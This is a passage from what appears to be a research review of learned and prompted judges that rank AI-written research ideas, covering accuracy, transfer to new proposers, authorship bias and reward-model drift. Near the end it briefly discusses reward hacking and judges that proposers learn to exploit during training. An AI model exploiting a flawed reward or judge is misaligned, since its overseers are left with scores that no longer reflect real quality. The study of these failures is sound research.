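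IdeaReward could also do well on these pairs by recognizing which model wrote each idea. Six language models of very different ability wrote the machine-written ideas, and IdeaReward had trained on 1,271 pairs in which the stronger model's idea always won. Llama 3.1 8B, by far the oldest of the six, wrote 30 of the 150 machine-written ideas in the two sets. If its share was the same in the AI-against-AI pairs, about a third of them paired one of its ideas with a newer model's. Xin and colleagues do not report how a rule that always picks the stronger model's idea would score. They also do not test a version of IdeaReward trained without ideas from one of the six models, so the 91% and 94% do not measure transfer to new proposers.

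Their appendix on shortcuts rules out some simple explanations for IdeaReward's average accuracy of about 96%. Over the 100 pairs in both sets, always picking the longer idea is right 55% of the time, picking the idea that mentions more datasets is right 63% of the time, and picking the one that mentions more baselines is right 69% of the time. But counting baselines works better here than on pairs of real papers, where it scores 57% on reviews and 44% on citations. Surface features evidently predict the right choice better when the ideas come from different authors.

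The appendix also contains a test in which the human ideas, which usually have the advantage, are the weaker ones. Xin and colleagues chose weak human ideas from papers with no citations or very poor reviews, had language models write ideas for the same research questions, and kept 60 pairs in which they judged the machine-written idea better. A judge that always prefers the human idea would score 0%. The Llama version of IdeaReward scored 71.6% and the Qwen version 76.7%, so both do much more than recognise human authors.

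They still did at least 21 points worse than on the pairs where human ideas usually win. A rough calculation can separate the judge's sense of quality from its preference for human authors. Suppose that the difference between its scores for two ideas is the sum of a quality gap, a fixed bonus for human authorship and a normally distributed error, and that the quality gap is the same size in both tests. The Qwen version's 98% and 76.7% then correspond to 2.05 and 0.73 standard deviations of the error:

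- quality gap + bonus = 2.05
- quality gap − bonus = 0.73

The quality gap is therefore 1.39 and the bonus 0.66. Without the bonus, the judge would be right 92% of the time, close to its 94% on pairs of machine-written ideas. Between a human-written and a machine-written idea of equal quality, it would pick the human-written one about 75% of the time. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 110 pairs. If the quality gaps were smaller in the reversed test, the true bonus is smaller too.

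IdeaReward's scores thus seem to reflect both real agreement with expert opinion and a moderate preference for human authors. This preference doesn't distort the ranking when one language model wrote every candidate, because it favors none of them. It does distort the ranking of a pool that mixes human and machine-written ideas, and it could distort a comparison between two language models if one writes more like a human researcher than the other. These results don't show whether IdeaReward can predict which machine-written ideas will work, because nobody carried those ideas out.

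### Prompted judges and three proposers

Bansal and colleagues offer the best comparison from prompted judges, because they measured the results of ideas from three language models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each worked on the same eight tasks from past data-science competitions. For each task, a model received a working solution of middling quality and proposed four changes to it. It then proposed two further changes to each of the four new solutions, making 12 ideas in total. Every idea had to be a single change that another engineer could make from the description alone. The model that proposed an idea also carried it out, and each run had to finish within 15 minutes. Of the 288 ideas, 269 were usable in the analysis.

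Five language models then predicted each idea's new score. In the table, the slope is the predicted change per unit of actual change, so a slope below 1 means the language model underestimates large effects. The fourth column gives the expected gain from running the language model's first choice, as a share of the gain from the best idea, under the normal model described earlier.

| Predictor | R² | Slope | Share of the best idea's gain | Correct direction |
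|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 70% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 64% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 62% | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 42% | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 36% | 69% |

More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest setting to 0.49 at the highest, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 hardly changed. The three strongest also did worse when they were given only the idea, without the code that implemented it, although most of these differences are within the margin of error. A judge given only a proposal's text, before anyone has written the code, will probably do somewhat worse than the results in the table.

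Chance accounts for only part of the wide variation between tasks. Each task has only about 34 usable ideas, and at that sample size a true R² of 0.49 could easily produce anything from 0.22 to 0.70. Opus 5.5's 0.39 and 0.43 on the two image tasks fall within that range. But its 0.94 on toxic comments is too high for chance to explain, and GPT-6 Astra's 0.02 on classifying leaves is too low, given its overall score.

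A few large effects can also dominate R². In a task to predict which requests for free pizza succeed, Fable 5.1 proposed adding an input for whether the giver's username is known. The change raised the score by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 predicted a rise of 2.96, while Kimi K3 predicted a fall of 0.54.

Bansal and colleagues told proposers either to improve the score or to worsen it, and the proposers differed in how often their ideas moved it in the requested direction. The last column below is the share of ideas whose direction one would predict correctly from that instruction alone. It counts every score that did not rise as a fall.

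| Proposer | Score rose when asked to improve it | Score rose when asked to worsen it | Direction matched the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88% | 15% | 86.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 15% | 73.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 27% | 62.5% |

Predicting the direction from the instruction alone would be right for about 74% of ideas, averaged over the three proposers. That is more accurate than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 and only eight percentage points below Opus 5.5. The predictors did not see the instruction, and the proposers were told not to hint at it. But a predictor that could detect whether an idea was meant to fail would gain a lot of accuracy that would not carry over to an ordinary pool, where every idea is meant to succeed.

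The same figures show how a learned judge could fail on a new proposer. Suppose the judge trained on Fable 5.1's ideas and learned to favour the ones Fable predicted would work, which it recognised from how they were written. Those predictions would be right for 86.5% of Fable's ideas. Kimi K3 is worse at predicting what will help, so even if the judge could recognise Kimi's predictions equally well, they would be right for only 62.5% of Kimi's ideas.

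### Self-preference and the executor

A prompted judge might also do badly on another model's ideas because it favours its own. Bansal and colleagues could test this because GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 were both proposers and predictors. For each of these models' ideas, they measured how far the proposer's prediction lay above its own fitted line and compared this with the same measure for the other four models. This removes differences in the quality of the ideas and in each model's general optimism. On average, the models rated their own ideas only 0.01 standard deviations higher than the others did (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08).

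Self-preference of that size would hardly change a ranking. But the test measures only whether a model overrates its own ideas on average. A model could show no such bias and still rank its own ideas more accurately than it ranks another model's. Checking this would require the R² for each combination of predictor and proposer, which the paper does not report.

When the proposer changes, the executor often changes too, because many agents implement their own ideas. The executor test described earlier used Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 on three tasks. The two executors' scores were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 58 of 66 ideas, and identical for 25 of them. Ideas that specified exact settings gave the same result under either executor.

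This is good evidence that the executor matters little for small, precise changes, but the agreement is less impressive than it sounds because many ideas in the main dataset changed the score by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. One executor could find a small improvement and the other a small loss, and the results would still count as close. Larger proposals also leave more to the executor. In the earlier example from *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, switching the executor halved the share of ideas that ran successfully.

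### Why a new proposer might hurt

For prompted judges, then, neither self-preference nor the executor looks like a major source of error, at least on small changes to data-science programs. If accuracy falls on a new proposer's ideas, the more likely cause is the ideas themselves, which may be harder to rank because they vary less in quality, or may contain methods that are rare in the judge's training data.

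Another weakness of learned judges is that training rewards any feature that predicts the label in the training source. For example, IdeaReward appears to prefer human authors, probably at least partly because its labels depended on authorship. Labels from experiments would not prevent this problem. If one proposer's ideas usually beat another's, a judge trained on both can lower its loss by learning to tell the two proposers apart. Training only on pairs of ideas from the same proposer would remove that incentive, but the judge could still learn writing habits that correlate with success for one proposer and not for the next.

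The problem is worse when the proposer is still being trained, because its ideas keep changing. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, therefore run about a tenth of the candidate groups for real and use the results to keep correcting the predicted scores.

Bansal and colleagues have released their data, so researchers could run a small version of the missing experiment. They could train a judge on about 180 ideas from two proposers, then have it rank the third proposer's ideas for the same tasks. They could repeat this with each proposer held out and compare the learned judge with the prompted ones on the same ideas. With about 90 test ideas per proposer, a measured correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.79, so the experiment could detect a large drop in accuracy but not a modest one.

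## Other datasets, fields and definitions of quality

Learned judges have kept part of their skill on new datasets, but often much less when the field or the definition of a good idea changes. Mule and colleagues tested this directly, using labels from experiments that had been run. They trained several judges on language-processing leaderboards, then tested them without further training on two other sets of pairs. One is the test set by Wen and colleagues, which shares no ideas with the training data, and the other contains 705 pairs from 46 leaderboards in fields such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction. All scores are order-consistent, meaning a judge must pick the right idea in both presentation orders, so independent guesses would get 25%.

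| Judge | Language-processing leaderboards | Pairs by Wen and colleagues | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, labels only | 77.1% | 63.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning only | 72.7% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, explanations from papers, then DAPO | 71.4% | 61.8% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, explanations from papers, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | 67.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, explanations from GPT-5, then DAPO | 68.9% | 56.5% | 41.1% |
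| Llama 3.1 8B, labels only | 56.5% | 41.9% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 61.1% | – | 46.0% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted, with related papers | – | 51.4% | – |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO are two variants of one reinforcement-learning algorithm. Two judges were trained on the same explanations and then with one variant each. Both scored 71.4% on familiar leaderboards, which gave no reason to prefer either, but one was almost six points better on the pairs by Wen and colleagues. The 67.5% is also slightly inflated, because it is the highest of six results on that set.

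The system that Wen and colleagues built for their own data scored 77.0%, almost ten points more than the best transferred judge. Weak transfer explains only part of that gap. Their system uses a much larger base model, GPT-4.1, and summaries of related papers, both of which made a large difference in their tests. Mule and colleagues' judges are given only the research goal and the two ideas, and were trained to predict results on single benchmarks instead of a majority vote over several. The test sets also differ a little, with 1,750 pairs in one study and 1,585 in the other. A fairer comparison would be with Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on Wen and colleagues' 6,000 training pairs, without the related papers.

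Harder pairs probably account for some of the fall from 77.1% to 63.4%. The leaderboard test leaves out near-ties, while Wen and colleagues set no minimum gap. On leaderboard pairs about one standard deviation apart, the same judge scored 70.9%, roughly halfway between the two figures.

Mule and colleagues stress that their best judge beat prompted GPT-4.1 by 16 points on this set. Some of that lead may come from more consistent answers rather than better judgment. If, for example, GPT-4.1 changed its answer on 30% of pairs when the two ideas were swapped, and the trained judge on 6%, their accuracies averaged over both orders would be 66.4% and 70.5%, a gap of about four points.

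The same uncertainty affects the labels-only judge's 45.7% score on other fields, where it lost its 16-point lead over GPT-5. On familiar leaderboards, the judge gave the same answer in both orders for 94% of pairs. If it was equally consistent on the new fields, its accuracy averaged over both orders was 48.7%, no better than a coin flip. If its answer changed with the order on 40% of pairs, that average was 65.7%, and averaging its answers over both orders might recover useful rankings.

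The 705 pairs also provide less evidence than 705 independent pairs would. They average 15 per leaderboard, so they cover at most about 280 ideas. Each metric produces its own pairs, so the same two ideas can appear more than once, even with opposite winners. The best reasoning judge's three-point advantage over the labels-only judge could easily be due to chance.

### New candidates and new tasks

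A judge can do well on new ideas for a familiar task partly because it has learned facts about the task, such as which scores are typical or which methods usually work. That knowledge may be useless for another task.

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict what a data-science program will print when it runs, including error messages, training logs and the validation score. The model takes as input the program, the installed packages, an overview of the data and the time limit. Its training data came from 497,056 runs of programs for 17 tasks, written by agents built on five language models. The test used 1,700 new programs for the same 17 tasks and excluded near-copies of training programs. Ko and colleagues reused the tasks deliberately because they treat each task as an environment and each program as a new action in it.

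They compared the model with two prompted language models and with simple rules that copy results from the training data:

| Predictor | Validation score within 5% | Correct error type, or correctly none |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-World | 78.1% | 86.4% |
| Copy the most similar training program | 55.6% | 41.1% |
| Use the task's most common result | 55.2% | 34.2% |
| Prompted DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18.6% | 57.2% |
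| Prompted Qwen3-Coder-Next | 16.3% | 27.5% |

MLE-World's 60-point lead over prompted DeepSeek on validation scores is weak evidence of how well it would do on an unfamiliar task. A rule that uses only the task's usual result gets more than half of the scores right, which accounts for about 37 points of the lead. For a new task, the usual result is unknown until several programs have run.

Error types look more promising. Guessing each task's most common result predicts them worse than prompting DeepSeek does, so MLE-World must have learned more about errors than what usually happens on each task. A missing package causes the same crash in any competition, so this kind of knowledge seems likely to carry over to new tasks. Holding out one task at a time would test how much of it carries over.

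A model can predict scores to within 5% and still fail to rank programs. For example, if the good programs for a task score between 0.80 and 0.84, predicting 0.82 for all of them is accurate to within 5% but gives them all the same rank.

### Predictors for neural architectures

Neural architecture search, the automated design of neural networks, uses learned judges called performance predictors, which estimate a network's accuracy from a description of its structure. In *Loss Functions for Predictor-based Neural Architecture Search*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared eight training losses on 13 tasks from five search spaces, or sets of allowed designs. In their main tests, they trained a new predictor for each space on 0.1% to 3% of its designs and had it rank the whole space. Like the MLE-World results, the resulting correlations measure how well a predictor ranks new candidates in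 a known space, not how well it transfers to a new one.

Researchers can more easily carry the training method from one search space to the next, but even that is unreliable. Ji and colleagues found no loss function that worked consistently well across search spaces, amounts of training data and types of predictor. The table shows results for two predictors on one search space, NAS-Bench-201, each trained on 1% of its designs. PINAT is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and AP is a simpler network. The last column gives the true rank of the best design in the predictor's top ten, so lower is better.

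| Predictor | Training loss | Kendall's tau | Best true rank in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINAT | Squared error | 0.62 | 147 |
| PINAT | Pairwise ranking | 0.67 | 8 |
| PINAT | Whole-list ranking | 0.68 | 22 |
| PINAT | Ranking weighted towards the best designs | 0.65 | 4 |
| AP | Squared error | 0.43 | 251 |
| AP | Pairwise ranking | 0.65 | 24 |
| AP | Whole-list ranking | 0.66 | 23 |
| AP | Ranking weighted towards the best designs | 0.43 | 113 |

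The weighted loss found the best designs with PINAT, but with AP it did much worse than the other two ranking losses, and its tau was also lower, at 0.43 against 0.65 and 0.66. With PINAT, rank correlation hardly reflects the differences between losses. Replacing squared error with the weighted loss raises PINAT's tau only from 0.62 to 0.65, but the best design in its top ten moves from 147th place to 4th. A judge of research ideas could therefore keep most of its rank correlation on a new source and still lose much of its ability to find the best ideas.

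The weighted losses also did worse than plain ranking losses when training data were extremely scarce. They put most of their weight on the best designs in the sample, which may be mediocre within the whole design space. An ordinary pairwise loss such as Bradley–Terry may be safer for a judge that learns from only a few results on a new task.

### A judge trained on citations

Tong and colleagues trained SciJudge to predict which of two papers has more citations. They report that its accuracy carries over to later papers, other fields and peer review. The table gives order-consistent accuracy for two of their models before and after training. The scores come from a version of the paper with 696,758 training pairs and differ slightly from the 69.7% and 82.7% in another version.

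| Test | Pairs | 30B model, before | 30B model, after | 4B model, before | 4B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, same collection | 728 | 66.3% | 80.6% | 60.3% | 75.3% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 514 | 71.6% | 78.2% | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 45.0% | 71.2% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| Review scores, ICLR submissions | 611 | 76.8% | 87.7% | 65.3% | 79.1% |

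Training helped both models on every test, though the gain on papers from 2025 was less than half the gain on the original collection. The later set contains a larger share of computer science, where the untrained models already did fairly well. In computer science, the 30-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points on the later papers and 9.7 on the original ones. In biology, the larger model gained 26 points, but the smaller one gained almost nothing.

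The largest gains in the paper are weak evidence of better scientific judgment. On the ICLR pairs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 1.6% to 73.7% after training. The untrained model must have changed its answer almost every time the two papers were swapped, so much of what it learned was to answer consistently.

The results on peer review are hard to reconcile with SciJudge's near-chance 51.6% on the review pairs by Xin and colleagues. The tests differ in several ways:

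- Tong and colleagues used only the top and bottom 10% of submissions by review score. The median gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a 10-point scale, while the other test accepts gaps as small as 0.5 points. Their untrained 30-billion-parameter model already scored 76.8%.
- They gave the judge titles and abstracts of finished papers, and abstracts often mention results. Xin and colleagues gave it proposals with results and method names removed, which they arranged in the same format.
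- The ICLR submissions date from 2017 to 2026. Many of them are probably also among the papers in the citation training data, so the judge may have learned how well some of these papers did.

All three differences would make the test by Tong and colleagues easier. The other test is closer to real use, because a judge of untested ideas is never given an abstract that includes results.

SciJudge also did worse on the citation pairs by Xin and colleagues, scoring 60.6%. They required the papers in a pair to be on very similar subjects, whereas Tong and colleagues matched only by broad category and date. Within a category such as machine learning, a judge can often succeed by knowing which topics are popular. In one example from the SciJudge paper, the judge picks a paper on an optimization algorithm over one on generating training instructions, partly on the grounds that optimization algorithms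 stay relevant for longer. That reason would not help it choose between two papers on optimization.

All of the transfer tests by Tong and colleagues use papers that researchers submitted or posted. The results did not indicate that SciJudge would agree with experts on only 20% of the pairs comparing a human idea with a machine-written one.

A change of format can lower a judge's accuracy even when the definition of quality stays the same. CycleReviewer and DeepReviewer were both trained to review complete papers. When Xin and colleagues tested them on proposals, CycleReviewer ordered 51.7% of review pairs correctly and DeepReviewer 58.1%, compared with 62.8% for a prompted Qwen3.8-27B.

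### From computer science to other fields

Tong and colleagues also trained judges on computer-science papers alone and tested them on other fields. The table compares these judges with ones trained on every field, again using order-consistent accuracy. "Other" covers economics, electrical engineering, quantitative biology, finance and statistics.

| Base model | Test field | Untrained | Trained on computer science | Trained on all fields |
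|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30B | Computer science | 73.8% | 79.1% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3, 30B | Mathematics | 70.5% | 63.9% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3, 30B | Physics | 59.4% | 65.8% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3, 30B | Other | 65.5% | 73.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | Computer science | 71.4% | 86.9% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | Mathematics | 61.5% | 78.7% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | Physics | 55.9% | 76.9% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | Other | 62.2% | 83.2% | 89.9% |

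Transfer depended heavily on the base model. In physics, training on computer science gave the Qwen2.5 model about 80% of the gain it got from training on all fields, but it gave the Qwen3 model only a third. In mathematics, the Qwen3 model did worse than before training, which contradicts the paper's claim of consistent improvement. The mathematics group has only about 120 pairs, judging by the percentages, so the drop may be due to chance.

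Both comparisons understate transfer somewhat, because the all-field judges were trained on more than four times as many pairs. But any gain from answering more consistently would appear in every field, even if the judge had learned nothing about physics or mathematics.

### A judge for each rater

People and models can disagree about which ideas are good even when the ideas and tasks stay the same. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how such disagreement affects learned judges. They collected 400 research requests on subjects from machine learning to economics and the humanities, and had five language models write a total of 2,000 ideas in response. Two PhD researchers and three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) each rated every idea.

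They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.8-27B on each rater's scores for 320 requests. The table shows how often each judge ordered pairs of ideas from the other 80 requests the same way as each rater. Chance agreement is about 50%.

| Trained on ratings by | Tested on Terra | Tested on Gemini | Tested on Haiku | Tested on PhD 1 | Tested on PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 77.4% | 83.6% | 82.7% | 67.1% | 62.0% |
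| Gemini | 76.0% | 91.9% | 90.7% | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Haiku | 76.8% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 54.4% | 45.8% |
| PhD 1 | 67.3% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD 2 | 59.9% | 60.3% | 60.0% | 74.7% | 80.0% |

The judges trained on the two researchers' ratings were largely interchangeable. After subtracting chance, PhD 1's judge had 82% of the skill of PhD 2's own judge at predicting PhD 2's ratings, and PhD 2's judge had 93% of the skill of PhD 1's own judge at predicting PhD 1's. The judge trained on Haiku's ratings had only 17% on PhD 1's ratings and was slightly below chance on PhD 2's. Ratings from language models cost little, but a judge trained on them may mostly learn which ideas language models rate highly.

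Two other differences confound the table's comparison between people and models. The language models scored novelty, feasibility and several other qualities, and Gu and colleagues added up the scores, while the researchers gave each idea one rating for how much they liked it. The judges trained on the models' ratings also read a literature review, which the judges trained on the researchers' ratings did not. Comparisons within each group of judges avoid both problems.

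Some of the agreement may also come from the judges recognizing which model wrote each idea. Each request has five ideas, apparently one from each of five models, which range from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge that had learned to rank these models could score well on new requests without assessing the ideas. Testing the judges on ideas from a sixth model would help to rule this out.

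### Rated novelty and later impact

Expert and model ratings may also fail to predict which ideas other researchers will take up. *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) tested this with a prompted judge, Qwen3-32B. Llama 3.3 wrote 200 ideas on ten machine learning topics, half with access to papers from before June 2023 and half from the topic name alone. Jiang searched 27,589 papers from the next 30 months for close matches to each idea. Each idea received the score of its most successful match, based on citations and acceptance at a major conference, or zero if it had no match.

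Among the 100 ideas written with access to papers, the judge's novelty ratings had a rank correlation of −0.29 with this score (95% interval about −0.46 to −0.10). Its ratings of expected impact also correlated negatively with the score (−0.22), but its feasibility ratings correlated positively (0.25). For the other 100 ideas, the correlation for novelty was −0.14, which is not clearly different from either zero or −0.29.

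This result is only limited evidence against the judge, because the score rewards ideas that resemble published work. A good idea that nobody pursued gets zero, and such ideas are often the most novel. Jiang acknowledges this bias. Some of Llama 3.3's ideas may also be versions of papers in its training data, which extend to December 2023, six months past the cutoff for the literature. Those ideas would match the papers closely but could look unoriginal to a judge also exposed to them.

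Even so, novelty ratings look like a poor training label for a judge meant to predict success. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers' excitement about AI ideas before execution likewise correlated negatively with their excitement afterwards.

### When mixed training sources help

Training on several sources can stop a judge from relying on a pattern that holds in only one of them. Suppose that each of two features points to one idea in every pair, and that their errors are independent. The first, say a longer description, points to the better idea in 80% of pairs from source A but only 30% from source B. The second, say a method that fixes a known weakness of the baseline, points to the better idea in 70% of pairs from each source.

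| Training data | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy on a source where length is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| A and B in equal parts | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A judge trained only on A follows length whenever the features disagree, because length is right more often in A. A judge trained on the mixed data follows the other feature, because length is right in only 55% of those pairs. Compared with the A-only judge, it scores 10 points lower on A and 20 points higher on the new source. The A-only judge would therefore score higher on a random held-out test from A, even though it transfers badly.

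Mixing training sources helps less when the judge can tell them apart. A language model could easily distinguish a leaderboard method from a machine-written proposal, and it might learn to use length as a cue in one source and ignore it in the other. Its behaviour on a third source would then be hard to predict. Mixing also can't remove a shortcut that works in every training source. For example, newer methods tend to win in published comparisons, so adding published papers may only strengthen a preference for newer methods.

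Labels from sources that define quality differently may conflict. Pooling the ratings of the two PhD researchers in TIGER would probably help, since the judge trained on each one's ratings did well on the other's. But if PhD 2's ratings were pooled with Haiku's, the same pair of ideas would often get opposite labels, and a single judge can do no better than predict a tie when labels are evenly split.

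The evidence from research ideas so far mostly favours training judges on a mix of fields. For seven of the eight base models that Tong and colleagues trained, the all-field judge beat the computer-science judge even on computer science. But the all-field judge also had over four times as much training data, which could explain the difference, since accuracy rose steadily with more data.

Xin and colleagues argue that judges need several quality signals, because judges trained on one signal did not do well on the others. Their judge, IdeaReward, did well on both reviews and citations, but it had learned from both, so neither result measures transfer to a new definition of quality. The competing judges also had different base models and input formats. A cleaner test would be to train copies of IdeaReward on reviews alone, citations alone and a mixture, using the same number of pairs for each,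 and score all three against experimental results.

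## Using the judge on a new source

When a team starts using a new language model to write its candidates, it usually has no evidence of how well its judge will rank them. Running some of the candidates would provide that evidence, but those runs use budget that the judge is supposed to save.

Suppose the new proposer has written 200 candidates for one task and the team can run only 60 of them. At the earlier average of 65 GPU-hours per run, 60 runs take 3,900 GPU-hours, and all 200 would take 13,000.

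### Testing the judge on a random sample

The team could proceed in four steps:

1. Pick some candidates at random, ignoring the judge's scores, and run them with the executor that will run the rest.
2. Score those candidates with the learned judge, a prompted judge and a simple rule such as "pick the longer idea". Calculate how well each set of scores correlates with the results, using only candidates from the new source.
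3. Continue with whichever judge ranks the sample best, retrain the learned judge on the new results, or drop it and choose at random.
4. In every later batch, run a few random candidates alongside the judge's choices, so that a fall in accuracy shows up.

The sample has to be random because testing only the candidates the judge scores highest would understate its correlation over the whole pool. Under the normal model used earlier, a correlation of 0.6 over the whole pool falls to about 0.36 among the top-scoring 30%, because their scores differ less. Testing only those candidates would also give no information about good ideas that the judge rejected.

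The labels need some care too. Zheng and colleagues found that the program with the better validation score, as calculated by the agent during a run, also had the better final test score in only 72.2% of pairs. A team that labels its sample with these validation scores will probably underestimate a good judge.

Thirty runs give only a rough estimate, since a measured correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.66. The team should therefore combine the result with what it already knew. If earlier transfer tests suggested a correlation of 0.4, give or take 0.2, a measured value of zero should lower the estimate to about 0.2.

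### What the test costs

The good ideas are the best 10% of the pool, or 20 candidates. The table shows how many of them the team can expect to find with its 60 runs, assuming the normal model and noiseless results. If the team chose all 60 at random, it would find 6.0 on average.

| Judge's true correlation on this source | Judge picks all 60 | 30 random runs, then the judge picks 30 |
|---|---|---|
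| −0.2 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| 0.4 | 11.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.6 | 14.7 | 12.4 |

With a correlation of 0.4, an untested judge finds 11.5 good ideas and wrongly discards 8.5. Testing it first uses half the budget, but the random runs in the test find three good ideas, so testing reduces the total found by 1.7.

If the only alternative to using the judge is to choose at random, the test is hardly worth running. Even a judge with a correlation of 0.2 does better than random choice, and a judge with no skill does no worse. The test would help only if the judge ranked this source's ideas backwards.

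The test is much more valuable when the team has a second judge to switch to. Suppose the learned judge has a correlation of 0.2 on the new source and a prompted judge has a correlation of 0.6. In a sample of 30, the prompted judge would have the higher correlation well over 90% of the time. The team could then use the prompted judge for the remaining runs and find 12.4 good ideas, compared with 8.6 if it had used the learned judge without testing it. On each later pool of the same size, the team would find 14.7 instead of 8.6.

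Retraining is also more worthwhile over several batches. If it raised the learned judge's correlation from 0.2 to 0.4, the team would find about three more good ideas in each later pool, having given up only about one to collect the sample. But 30 results are not much to learn from, and the team also needs to test the retrained judge on results it has not learned from. It could train on 24 results, test on the other six, and rotate until every result has been in a test group.

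### How much error each use tolerates

A judge can be good enough for one purpose but not another. The next table uses the same pool of 200 candidates, 20 of which are good ideas.

| Correlation | Good ideas lost by discarding the worst quarter | Good ideas lost by discarding the worst half | Share of the possible gain from picking one of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 20% |
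| 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 60% |

Discarding the worst candidates requires the least accuracy from a judge. A judge with a correlation of 0.4 can save 50 runs while losing 1.4 good ideas, because it has to badly underrate a good idea to put it in the bottom quarter.

Best-of-n selection is more demanding, since the team runs only one candidate and a single mistake wastes the run. Accuracy also falls as n grows. On a subset of their data, the prompted judge that Zheng and colleagues tested chose the better of two programs 61.3% of the time, but the best of five only 31.1% of the time, where chance is 20%.

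The judge needs to be most accurate when its scores are used to train a proposer, because a mistake then changes all later candidates rather than affecting only one batch, as it would in selection. If the judge overrates some kind of idea, training makes the proposer write more ideas of that kind.

An accurate judge can also train a proposer badly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how fast a language model improves when reinforcement learning maximises a reward model's score. Pair accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of learning also depends on how far apart they are. A judge that ranks every idea correctly but scores them all between 0.50 and 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1 gives the proposer almost no signal about which ideas to write more often.

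They proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of the scores to the power of −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit is ten times longer. The variance depends on the proposer as well as the judge, so a reward model can work well for one language model but give almost the same score to everything another produces. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. A team with a new proposer therefore has reason to check the spread of the judge's scores on the random sample as well as their correlation with the results.

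### Why training keeps creating new sources

Each training step changes the proposer, so its next candidates come from a slightly different source. After many steps, its candidates may have little in common with those the judge learned from.

In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects a judge, using general text rather than research ideas and mostly very small language models. In four of their tasks, a program could calculate the true reward, for example by counting how many words from a fixed list appeared in a text. They trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons, froze it, and used it as the judge to train a proposer. During training, they checked how often the judge correctly ordered two of the proposer's current texts. On most tasks its accuracy fell, at some points to about 50%, no better than chance.

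Their remedy, D2PO, alternates between two phases. The judge labels many pairs of the proposer's texts, and the proposer learns from them. Then a small number of recent pairs get labels from the true reward, which are used to update both the judge and the proposer. With 1,600 initial labels and 1,000 to 4,000 new ones, the judge stayed better than chance throughout and became more accurate on some tasks. It did so with far fewer labels than the frozen judge had, which suggests that recent labels matter more than a larger number of old ones.

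Two details are useful for anyone refreshing a judge of research ideas:

- Singhal and colleagues usually labelled the pairs that the judge found hardest to separate, but random pairs worked about as well. A team can therefore use the same random runs both to test its judge and to retrain it.
- Only true labels updated the judge. When the proposer acted as its own judge and also learned from its own labels, it did worse on three of the four tasks.

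In a more realistic test with chatbot answers, refreshing the judge helped early in training, but less than it had on the artificial tasks.

In the closest result for research ideas, described earlier, Lin and colleagues found that a fixed prompted judge fell below chance while one with refreshed records stayed above it. Collecting new labels takes much more compute in this setting. Singhal and colleagues used 1,000 new labels in their smallest test, each comparing two texts. Labelling that many pairs of untested ideas, with a separate 65 GPU-hour run for each idea, would take 130,000 GPU-hours. Comparing every pair within a batch would need far fewer runs, but the labels would no longer be independent.

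### Refreshing the judge since D2PO

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the need for new labels by reusing old ones. It retrains the judge every few updates and gives more weight to old examples that the current proposer would be likely to write. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but it requires the probability that the original language model assigned to each old text, which is not available for a judge trained on published papers.

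Other methods update the judge continuously. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a model to write critiques and uses a second model to score them. At every training step, the second model first learns from human-labelled examples of the latest critiques and then scores the rest. *RLAnything* (2026) trains the judge and the proposer together, using the proposer's attempts to train the judge.

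A judge refreshed at one stage of training can become unreliable if training continues for too long. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested repaired reward functions in simulated control tasks. In a glucose-monitoring task, the repaired function worked when a new model trained for about as long as the repair had taken, but performance got worse with much longer training.

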